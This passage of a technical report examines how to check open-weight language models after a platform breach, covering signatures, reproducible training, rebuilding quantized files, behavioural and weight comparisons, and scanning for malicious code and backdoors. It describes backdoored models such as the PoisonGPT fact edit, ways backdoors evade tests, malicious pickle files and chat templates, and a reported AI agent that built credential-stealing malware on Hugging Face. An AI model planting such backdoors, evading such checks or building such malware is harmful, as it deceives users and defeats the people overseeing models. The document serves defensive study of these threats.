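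The effect on model signatures depends on which algorithms are weak. If only encryption is weak, an attacker might be able to read secrets such as access tokens, but existing signatures would remain sound. If a signature algorithm is weak, an attacker might be able to forge a publisher's signature on any file using only the publisher's public key, so a valid signature would no longer show that a file came from the publisher. A weak hash function could be even worse if it let an attacker make a different file with the same hash, because the original signature would be valid for both files.

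The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used type of key. That is reassuring for Maven Central, where Schorlemmer and colleagues found that 96% of signatures were made with RSA keys. It is less reassuring for models, because Sigstore and npm commonly use ECDSA, a different algorithm. The announcement neither shows that ECDSA is weak nor rules it out.

An old signature can still be useful after its algorithm is broken, if someone can prove when it was made. A forger in 2027 could sign an altered model, but could not add it to a copy of the transparency log that a university saved in 2026. The log depends on hashes, so the saved copy would remain good evidence as long as the hash function remained secure. Publishers can prepare by keeping dated hashes of their releases outside the platform and signing the original files again with a post-quantum algorithm.

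## Rebuilding a model from its declared inputs

An intruder who controls a project's build system can get a valid signature on a malicious file. In ordinary software, the usual defence is to build the program again somewhere else. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the file that people run. If the build is reproducible, anyone who repeats it from the same source code with the same tools gets identical bytes, so an outsider can rebuild the program and compare its hash with the published file's. The outsider needs source code and tools they can trust, but not a copy of the finished file from before the breach.

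How well rebuilding works depends on how the model was made. A model trained from scratch comes from a huge amount of data, a lot of code and many settings, and hardly anyone can repeat the process. A file derived from an existing model, for example by changing its format or quantizing it, comes from one or two files and a short command, so a user can often repeat the process exactly.

### Why training again gives different weights

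Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so nearly every addition involves rounding, and a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

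A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and combines the parts in an order that varies between chips, and sometimes between runs on one chip. The order can change the last digit of the result, and because each training step starts from the previous step's weights, that small difference can spread to nearly all of them. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of language models with one-bit weights, repeated runs with the same random seed and settings differed in prediction error by up to about 0.02 nats, the usual unit for this error, because of the order of sums.

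*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of differing results. Different makes of chip generate different random numbers from the same seed. Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when calculating a × b + c. Changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training data. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on one machine, but someone with a different machine may consistently get a different result.

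A bigger obstacle is that publishers of open-weight models often keep some or all of their training data private. Training a large model also costs far more than anyone would pay to check a download. Even if someone did pay, comparing the retrained weights with the hosted ones would show little, because honest retraining could change almost all of the parameters, while the backdoor that Fogel and colleagues put into a Qwen model changed only a tiny share of them.

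### Training that others can repeat

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact repetition is an engineering problem with tradeoffs, not a fundamental limit. Its evidence comes mostly from running finished models, which is easier than training them. Engineers got identical output from Qwen3-8B a thousand times in a row, with a slowdown of about 61.5%, and a later version reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

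Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did the same for an entire training run. They fixed the order of every sum, used a single rounding convention and generated random numbers in a way that doesn't depend on the chip. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs and ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. They published the data, the code and hashes for every step, so anyone can repeat a step on their own computer and check that the bytes match.

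Repeating the whole run is too much for one person. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, a step would take one of those GPUs about 15 minutes, and all 85,000 or so steps would take nearly two and a half years. They hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps, but the volunteers would have to cover nearly every step to rule out tampering. If someone had edited the weights once during training, only that step would fail the check, because every later step would be a correct calculation from the edited weights. A thousand volunteers who each checked a different random step would have about a 1.2% chance of finding the edit.

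*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Gensyn project, is meant for customers who pay others to train a model. The customer hires at least two trainers to do the same job. If their final hashes differ, a referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step. The referee repeats that one operation to see who got it wrong. The customer ends up with the right model as long as at least one trainer is honest. On a single GPU, making the arithmetic reproducible added 67% to the time for training a Llama model with one billion parameters, and 126% for fine-tuning one with eight billion. The customer also has to pay for the training at least twice.

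*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) needs only one trainer, who doesn't have to be honest. The trainer records a hash of the complete training state at each step, and has to hand over the hashes before learning which steps the auditor will repeat. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, replaying 2,100 steps gave identical bytes, and making the training deterministic slowed it by 9–11%. An auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of picking the bad step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of picking at least one if there are ten. Concentrating on steps with unusual statistics helped with some kinds of cheating, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates was among those steps.

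None of these methods can help if the publisher trained the model in the ordinary way and kept no such records. If the records do exist, the publisher's final hash is enough to check whether a platform altered the model, without repeating the training. Repeating the training can also show whether the publisher's file was what it should have been before it reached the platform, which a hash comparison can't.

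### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof of training, the auditor wouldn't have to repeat the training. The trainer would supply a short proof that every step was calculated correctly, and anyone could check it within seconds. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the data or the weights.

Most of the work is in producing the proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. The largest models with proofs of this kind have 13 billion parameters, and the proofs cover only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of extra weights called an adapter. In *zkLoRA* (2025), Liao, Wang and colleagues needed about 249 seconds to prove one step on one training example with the slowest model, plus 554 seconds to prepare the cryptographic commitments. A thousand such steps would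 take about nine days, and most real fine-tuning uses many examples per step. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system, which took 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of the adapter.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proofs of full training impractical for large language models. In *zkLLMPoT*, the trainer instead proves the finished model's score on a test, which the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The method needs no training records, so it would work for a model already on a platform. But anyone can download a public model and run the test themselves, and a backdoored model could still score normally. The method is more useful for companies that want to keep their weights private.

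### Attestation by the hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. In hardware attestation, the processor measures the software it has loaded when the program starts and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature to learn which program the processor loaded. The check took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026) on a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU.

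Estimates of how much an enclave slows training vary widely. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, mainly because the GPUs had to encrypt every message they exchanged. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to about three times. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown of 10–13% on eight newer GPUs, with models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters, although it rose to 24% with a lower-precision number format.

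Better chips probably explain part of the improvement. According to Asad and Grunseid's *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 left the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected, and the next generation encrypts both. But Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they measured its speed on one machine without testing its security.

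Attestation replaces trust in whoever ran the training with trust in Intel or NVIDIA. Enclaves are also more vulnerable to physical attack than cryptographic proofs, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes as the tradeoff for their low overhead. An attested program can still do harm if its declared inputs are bad. If the training data contained a backdoor, an enclave running the program correctly would still train the backdoor into the model.

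Attesting to the model's bytes when someone loads it might be more useful after a breach. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing a model on the GPU that will run it, as Sentry does, and having the hardware sign the result. This would work for any published model, however its publisher trained it. So far only the fast hashing exists, and the paper lists attestation as a future feature that depends on new Intel hardware. A user would still need a trustworthy hash from before the breach to compare with the signed one.

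| Method | Largest model tested | Measured cost | Could it check a model already published without training records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable training (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion parameters | About 5 times slower | No |
| Refereed training (Arun and colleagues) | 8 billion, fine-tuning only | 126% more time, for each trainer | No |
| Replaying recorded steps (Xia and colleagues) | 14 billion, fine-tuning only | 9–11% more time, plus the audit | No |
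| Proof of fine-tuning (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 13 minutes for one step on one example | No |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Yes, but it proves only the score |
| Training in an enclave (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion | 10–13% more time, or 24% at lower precision | No |

### Repeating a quantization

Deriving one file from another is far easier to repeat. Converting a PyTorch file to Safetensors only rearranges the numbers. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Adding an adapter to a model means calculating

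W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

for each weight matrix the adapter changes. Here W₀ is the original matrix, A and B are the adapter's two small matrices, r is the dimension they share, and α is a scaling factor. Merges and adapters involve sums, so different hardware may change the last digits, but there are no thousands of later steps to magnify the difference.

Suppose a user has downloaded a quantized copy of Qwen3-8B that a stranger made with llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers. The user also has Alibaba's original, and its hashes match a record from before the breach. The stranger has listed the llama.cpp version and settings on the model's page.

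The user installs that version, converts the original to GGUF and runs the quantization command with the same settings. The stranger may also have used an importance matrix, a file that estimates how much each weight affects the output, so that llama.cpp can round the important ones more carefully. Qwen's documentation explains how to compute one by running the model on a sample text. The user should ask for the stranger's matrix instead, because a different GPU can add numbers in a different order, which can change the matrix slightly and alter the rounding. The user then compares the SHA-256 hashes of the two quantized files.

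If the rebuilt file matches the platform's, the platform's file is exactly what llama.cpp produces from the declared inputs. The match also covers the tokenizer and the chat template, since GGUF keeps them in the same file. A match doesn't show that the inputs were trustworthy. A backdoor in Alibaba's original could survive quantization in both copies, and a tampered version of llama.cpp would produce the same bad file twice. A malicious uploader might also be able to design an importance matrix that steers the rounding.

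A mismatch will usually have an innocent cause. Debian's manual page for the quantization command lists options for storing selected tensors at a different precision, removing layers, keeping the output in several pieces and overwriting metadata. The stranger may have used one and forgotten to mention it. The llama.cpp version may also be wrong. A quantization service on Hugging Face updates its copy every six hours, so two files from the same day can come from different versions. Or Alibaba may have corrected the chat template after the stranger made the copy.

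The user can narrow down the cause with *llama-gguf-hash*, a tool that comes with llama.cpp and hashes every tensor separately. If all the tensors match, the difference is in the metadata, and the user should carefully read the chat template stored there. If only a few tensors differ, the stranger may have stored them at higher precision, or someone may have changed them. The tool's default hash is fast and meant to catch accidental differences, but an attacker might be able to forge a match, so the user should choose the SHA-256 option.

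### How much of a platform's catalogue this could cover

After a breach, a platform could start with the conversions its own services made, such as those from Hugging Face's conversion bot, which HiddenLayer showed an intruder could hijack. Where the original PyTorch file is still in the repository, the platform could open it and the converted file on an isolated machine and compare every number, without needing the old version of the converter. This check would be needed even if the bot had run in an enclave, because attestation covers the software present at the start, and HiddenLayer's malicious code ran later, when the converter opened the file.

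Rebuilding can also find bad copies that a comparison with old hashes would miss, such as a quantized copy that someone made in good faith from an original whose tokenizer had been altered. Quantizing the restored original would give a different hash from the copy's, and the metadata would show the altered tokenizer.

Many of the three million models on Hugging Face derive from others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution. Many of the derived models are fine-tuned, and nobody can rebuild a fine-tuned model exactly without the data and a repeatable training process. A quantized copy of a fine-tuned model can be traced only as far as the fine-tuned model, which needs its own trustworthy hash. Tests on finished weights may suggest which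 model another came from, but they can't confirm that nobody changed anything else.

Nobody seems to have counted how many models come with enough information to rebuild them. If a fifth of the catalogue consisted of conversions, quantizations and merges, and one in ten of those had complete records, a platform could check about 60,000 models, or 2%. Both fractions are guesses, and the second may be too high, since uploaders have had little reason to record exact versions or publish their importance matrices. Platforms could increase the share with complete records with little effort by having their own conversion and quantization services save this information, ideally in a signed provenance statement. Even then, every rebuild would start from an original that had to be verified another way.

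## Comparing a model's behaviour with an earlier copy

Suppose the hospital with a June copy of its model downloads the model again after the breach, and the weights file has a different hash. The hospital knows that the file has changed, but not whether the publisher fixed a mistake or an intruder added a backdoor. It can learn more by running both copies on the same prompts and comparing the results, which is called behavioural diffing, or by comparing the numbers inside the two copies. If all the hashes match, the copies are identical and there is no need to compare them further.

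A bank that uses the model through a hosted service has no file to hash, because the service runs the model on its own machines and sends back text. The bank can only compare the model's answers with ones it saved before the breach, or with answers from a trusted copy of the model.

In both cases, the tester starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two models are the same, and raises an alarm if the results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but makes the test less likely to detect a real change.

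### Benchmark scores

The simplest comparison is to give both copies the same test. The null hypothesis is that they are equally accurate. The tester needs only questions with known answers and the earlier copy's score on them.

In July 2023, Huynh and Hardouin showed in *PoisonGPT* that a benchmark score can barely change when someone edits a model. They used an editing method called ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. According to the AI Incident Database, Huynh later said that the model was "essentially the same as the original" apart from the moon landing. They uploaded the edited model under the misspelt account name "EleuterAI" and did not alter EleutherAI's own repository,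 but an intruder with write access could have made the same edit there.

ToxiGen is a test of toxic language and is unlikely to include questions about the moon, so the small difference is unsurprising. A 0.1% difference on a test of a thousand questions is one answer.

Comparing two copies' benchmark answers question by question can reveal more than comparing their total scores, because a total hides changes that cancel out. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, asking each of 100 algebra questions ten times. They made 290 variants of five models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or removing weights. The test had an AUC of 0.878, meaning that a changed model looked more different from the original than an unchanged one did about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But these changes affected weights throughout the model,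 whereas ROME is designed to change one fact and leave the rest alone.

Current methods would easily catch PoisonGPT if the tester had both sets of weights. They would probably miss it if the tester could only use the model through a hosted service and didn't ask about the moon landing.

### The odds of hitting a trigger

A tester might hope to make up for not knowing the right question by asking a great many. If a random prompt sets off the hidden behaviour with probability q, the chance that n prompts reveal it at least once is

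1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose a backdoor responds to a rare phrase that appears in one prompt in a billion. A million random prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of setting it off. The tester would need about 690 million prompts for a 50% chance and three billion for a 95% chance. If each answer has 100 tokens and a million tokens cost $3, a million prompts would cost about $300 and three billion about $900,000. If the attacker chose a longer, rarer phrase, even three billion prompts would probably miss the backdoor.

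Broad triggers are much easier to find. If one prompt in a thousand sets off the behaviour, 3,000 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it.

The earlier copy helps the tester recognise the hidden behaviour, because the two copies give different answers when the trigger appears, but it doesn't make the trigger any more likely to appear. On a service that handles 100 million prompts a day, ordinary users would together hit a one-in-a-billion trigger about once every ten days. The user who hit it would have no second answer to compare, though, and might take the result for an ordinary mistake.

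This arithmetic applies only to seeing the hidden behaviour itself. Adding a backdoor can also slightly change a model's answers to ordinary prompts, and a sensitive test might detect that change without using the trigger.

### Testing a model behind a service

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a standard statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the service and a trusted copy give each possible answer to the chosen prompts with the same probability. The tester collects ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both. To measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, the tester counts the positions where they have the same token. The test then calculates

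(average similarity within the trusted copy's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

The result should be close to zero if both groups come from the same model. To set a threshold, the tester repeats the calculation many times with two groups from the trusted copy and picks a value that only 5% of the results exceed.

In simulations, the test had a median detection power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could often detect that someone had fine-tuned a model on computer code, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia, so fine-tuning can change a model's answers to unrelated prompts. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama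 models, and 11 gave answers that didn't match those produced by Meta's weights.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass does not certify that a service is running the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. For the same reason, PoisonGPT would very probably have passed.

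Some services also report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. In their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" ten times, requested one token of output each time, and averaged the logarithms of the reported probabilities. They then tested whether these values came from the same distribution before and after a possible change. On the same 290 variants, this test had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. None of the methods detected LoRA changes well. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. An attacker could also keep changes small, though changes that small might not be enough to add a backdoor.

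Researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each a single model from a single provider) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. In one case the token probabilities stayed the same but the tokens' text changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. The malicious tokenizer edits that Divyanshu described could leave a similar sign, but only if the edited entry was among the few tokens the service reported. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

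*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only the model's output tokens. When the temperature (the randomness setting) is zero, a model should always pick its most likely token. But on some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and small rounding differences determine which one appears, so repeating the prompt can produce either. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. The null hypothesis is that the same tokens still appear.

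Suppose a tester records 50 answers to a prompt with two equally likely answers, and later asks three more times. Even if the model hasn't changed, all three new answers will be the same a quarter of the time, which would be a false alarm. The method therefore uses five prompts and measures how far the answers have shifted overall. It had an AUC of about 0.9 on small changes, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Over 23 days it found lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. Together AI's changelog explained one of them. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

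Both methods need samples from before the breach, but a tester who has a trusted copy of the weights does not. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) feeds the service's answer through the trusted copy and checks, token by token, whether that copy would have made the same choice. The null hypothesis is that the service used the stated weights and settings, so any mismatch comes from rounding. At ordinary temperatures, the test works only if the service lets the tester set the random seed. More than 98% of tokens then match, and the test can detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. At temperature zero no seed is needed, so anyone can check an open model today. However, an intruder could serve the original model at temperature zero and an altered one for all other requests.

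The bank could use this method if it had a copy of the model from before the breach, or could get one from the hospital. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on reduced precision and wrong settings, but not on edited weights, so it is unknown how well it would detect a backdoor.

### Innocent differences

Two honest services can run the same weights and still give different answers. The rounding differences that make training hard to repeat also affect a finished model's answers, and they vary with the chip, the software and the number of requests processed in one batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which engineers sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Answers can also differ because many services quantize models to save money or add their own instructions to each prompt.

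A hospital with both model files can avoid most other causes of differences in output by running the files on the same machine, with the same software, settings and batch size. Any difference that remains then probably comes from the files. A customer of a hosted service can't control these conditions.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asks models for random numbers, which each model picks with its own characteristic biases, and tests the null hypothesis that every answer comes from the advertised model. Among pairs of models different enough to test, it detected a substitution affecting 30% of requests 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. But in comparisons between providers offering the same model, the test flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in quantization and low-level GPU code, which would have left someone looking for an intruder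 with 14 alarms to investigate.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, builds these differences into the null hypothesis that some legitimate configuration of the claimed model produced the answers. The tester runs a trusted copy under 16 to 19 configurations with different temperatures, repetition penalties and other settings. The test measures how unlikely each of the service's answers would be coming from the trusted copy. It then adjusts for a shift that affects all the answers, as a provider's settings would, and counts the answers that still look very unlikely. The alarm threshold is high enough to tolerate every configuration in the set.

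API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a different model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Model Equality Testing, detected no substitutions once the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate the same configurations. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. API-TAIL never detected this model when it answered 10% of requests, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered 25%.

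| Test | What the tester needs | Reported detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 answers each from the service and a trusted copy | 77.4% median power against quantization and watermarks | 5% |
| Token probabilities | 10 one-token answers with probabilities, before and after | AUC 0.915 on small changes | Depends on the threshold |
| Near-tied prompts | 5 prompts, with 50 answers each before and 3 after | AUC about 0.9 on small changes | Depends on the threshold |
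| Token-by-token check (Karvonen and colleagues) | Trusted weights and 300 tokens of output | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization | AUC measured at a 1% rate |
| Random numbers (Zhang and colleagues) | Labelled answers from the real model and likely substitutes | 85% average power when 30% of requests go elsewhere | 1.7% |
| API-TAIL | Trusted weights and 200 answers | At least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of requests go elsewhere | At most 6.9% |

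Researchers developed most of these tests to catch providers that cut costs or change models without telling anyone. Such a provider may not care whether its cheaper model writes differently, but an intruder who wants a backdoor to last has a strong reason to keep ordinary answers the same. None of the figures in the table measures how often a test would detect a backdoor built that way. If the intruder sends the altered model to only one customer, only a test run from that customer's account could detect the change.

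### Comparing the weights

A tester who has both sets of weights can look directly at what changed. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) put backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, and compared several ways of finding them without knowing the trigger. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and finds the directions in which training changed each layer most. It then translates each direction into a ranked list of words, using an estimate of how that direction would affect the output through the later layers. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

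Comparing the two models' weights put a word that identified the backdoor among the first ten results in 11 of 12 settings. Comparing their output probabilities on ordinary text worked just as well at first. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained the backdoored models to behave like the original on prompts without the trigger, that comparison mostly failed, and so did a comparison of the models' internal activity. The weight comparison was mostly unaffected by this training, but it failed when they shuffled the order of a layer's internal units, which makes the weights look different everywhere without changing the model's answers. The other two comparisons could still find the backdoor in that case, so a tester should use more than one method.

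A search for a backdoor starts from the assumption that the changes came from harmless training, and false alarms are hard to rule out. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger in the weights, ranked it as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to notice, whether or not the phrase changed the model's behaviour. The researchers give no overall false-alarm rate, because their scoring depends on knowing the backdoor's words in advance.

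Other studies report error rates. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites TRACE, which judges a change to the weights by comparing it with known harmful and harmless changes. TRACE reached an average AUC of 0.72 on backdoors with triggers, and needed examples of backdoored changes to do so. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, another method, Watch the Weights, stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false alarm rate under 1%. But it flags suspicious prompts while the model is running, so it detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

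The problem is easier after a breach than in these experiments, where a fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from its base and the tester has to separate a backdoor from thousands of legitimate changes. If the platform claims to be serving the same revision as in June, any difference in the weights needs an explanation, and even shuffled units would be suspicious. A new revision that someone pushed with a stolen token is harder to check, because it might combine a genuine-looking improvement with a backdoor.

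PoisonGPT would be an easy case because ROME normally changes a single weight matrix by adding a rank-one matrix, which contains only one direction. Subtracting the original weights would isolate that direction. Translating it into words might even produce "Gagarin", though Petrowitsch and colleagues tested fine-tuned models, not edits of this kind.

### Descent from a named base model

If no earlier copy of a model exists but its page names a well-known base model, such as Llama 2, a tester can at least check that claim against a trustworthy copy of the base. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a way to do this using only the weights. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from separate random weights.

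Most language models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which reads the model's current state through one matrix and writes a correction through another. Thakur and Khoury multiply the two matrices to get a square matrix M of width d. Separately trained models tend to share one feature, which is that M contains a multiple of the identity matrix I. They remove that part:

R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal. The remainder is specific to the model's own training history. The lineage score is the average similarity of R between matching blocks, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

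Two documented descendants of Llama 2 scored above 0.99. A third, CodeLlama, had gone through much more training and scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with the same architecture all scored below 0.001. In tests on small GPT-2 models, the score separated descendants from unrelated models perfectly, even after quantization or the removal of 70% of the weights. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because the threshold is the highest score among only seven unrelated models. The theory guarantees only that another unrelated model would pass at most one time in eight.

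If a model is supposed to come from Llama 2, a score near zero would be a serious warning, since an intruder might have replaced it with a different model. A high score rules out that kind of replacement but does not show that nobody added anything. When Thakur and Khoury merged small LoRA adapters into their GPT-2 models, the average score was still 0.998, and an adapter can carry a backdoor. PoisonGPT would probably score close to 1 against GPT-J-6B, because nearly all of its weights are the same.

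The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. It doesn't cover the tokenizer or chat template either.

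## Scanning for malicious code and backdoors

A platform that has no earlier copy of a model can still scan the current one for signs of harm, but platforms use the word "scan" for two very different checks. A malware scan looks for code that would run on the user's machine when they load the model. A backdoor scan looks for hidden behaviour in the weights. Neither can replace the other, because a Safetensors file with poisoned weights contains no code for a malware scan to find, and a repository that steals passwords may contain no weights.

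The word "backdoor" is ambiguous too, since it can refer to malicious code or to poisoned weights. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* is about code that runs on users' machines. A user who reads that a platform "scanned for backdoors" therefore has to ask what it scanned. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes them, recommending ordinary malware tools for malicious code and treating poisoned weights as the harder problem.

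### Code that runs when a model loads

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Some of these instructions call Python functions, and the format allows harmful ones. A pickle scanner reads the instructions without running them and checks the functions they would call against its own list. If that list names dangerous functions, an attacker can look for one it omits. A scanner that instead allows only functions known to be safe will raise false alarms about harmless models that use unusual ones.

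Hugging Face runs a scanner of this type called Picklescan. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* describes two models that got past it and were found by the security company ReversingLabs in February 2025. Each contained a reverse shell, which connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine. PyTorch normally packs its files as ZIP archives, but the attacker used the 7z format to evade the scanner.

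Hugging Face has added other scanners. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* reports that users can now see JFrog's scan results on the platform. Hugging Face also uses VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. It sent VirusTotal every file from the repositories that HiddenLayer studied after the July intrusion, and researchers with a subscription can still get them there. If VirusTotal received a model's files before a breach, its copies could also serve as an independent baseline for checking whether the model was altered, because they are stored outside the platform.

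A malicious repository can run code without a pickle file. On 24 November 2026, a new account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", whose files contained a program for stealing credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises a JFrog report, describes three ways the program was set up to run. The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which would run if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. Two pickle files contained the same program. The chat template was written to escape the restricted environment in which Transformers processes templates.

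PyTorch 2.6 and later block malicious pickle files by default. Up-to-date versions of Transformers block malicious templates, but some servers process templates without that protection. Malicious custom Python code still runs for anyone who has allowed custom code.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weights. According to ThreatRoundup, Hugging Face gave no warning about this one.

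A pickle scanner had nothing to examine in the second repository. Many legitimate models also come with Python files, so the presence of one is weak evidence of an attack, and a scanner has to work out what the code does. The program sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so a company monitoring its network might have mistaken the traffic for normal use of the platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim. The missing warning therefore seems to have done no damage, but only because somebody noticed the account quickly.

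After a breach, an intruder with write access could add a malicious Python file to a trusted repository. People who had already turned on `trust_remote_code` for the original version would run the new file at their next download, unless they had pinned a revision. A malware scan might miss the file, but comparing the repository with an old list of its files would reveal it immediately.

### Working backwards to a trigger

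A detector for backdoors in weights has to find a behaviour that almost no input sets off. One approach, trigger inversion, picks a possible behaviour and searches for a trigger that causes it. For a model that identifies street signs, the detector chooses one answer, such as "speed limit", and adjusts a patch of pixels until adding the patch to any picture makes the model give that answer. If a very small patch is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

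The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and the programme ran them on models the teams had not seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, with acceptable results in more than half of the rounds.

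Results varied with the team as well as the task. In the four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, a detector from Purdue University had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.92, while Indiana University's scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in the three rounds where the report lists it. In a round on language models in April 2024, detectors from Purdue and the research institute SRI both scored 1.00, which means they ranked practically every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one.

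That perfect score is for an easy kind of backdoor. In the April 2024 round, each trigger was a fixed piece of text that led to a fixed response, and the organisers included a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, so it doesn't give the share of clean models the detector would flag at a particular threshold. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem and call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them.

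Backdoors in language models are hard to detect because there are so many possible triggers. Modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows at least 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens. A detector can't try every combination, and it can't adjust text smoothly as it can with pixels.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that greatly narrows the search for a backdoor's trigger. It relies on the finding that a model trained on backdoor examples tends to memorise them and can often be made to repeat them. The scanner needs the model's files but no earlier copy of the model, and it works in four steps.

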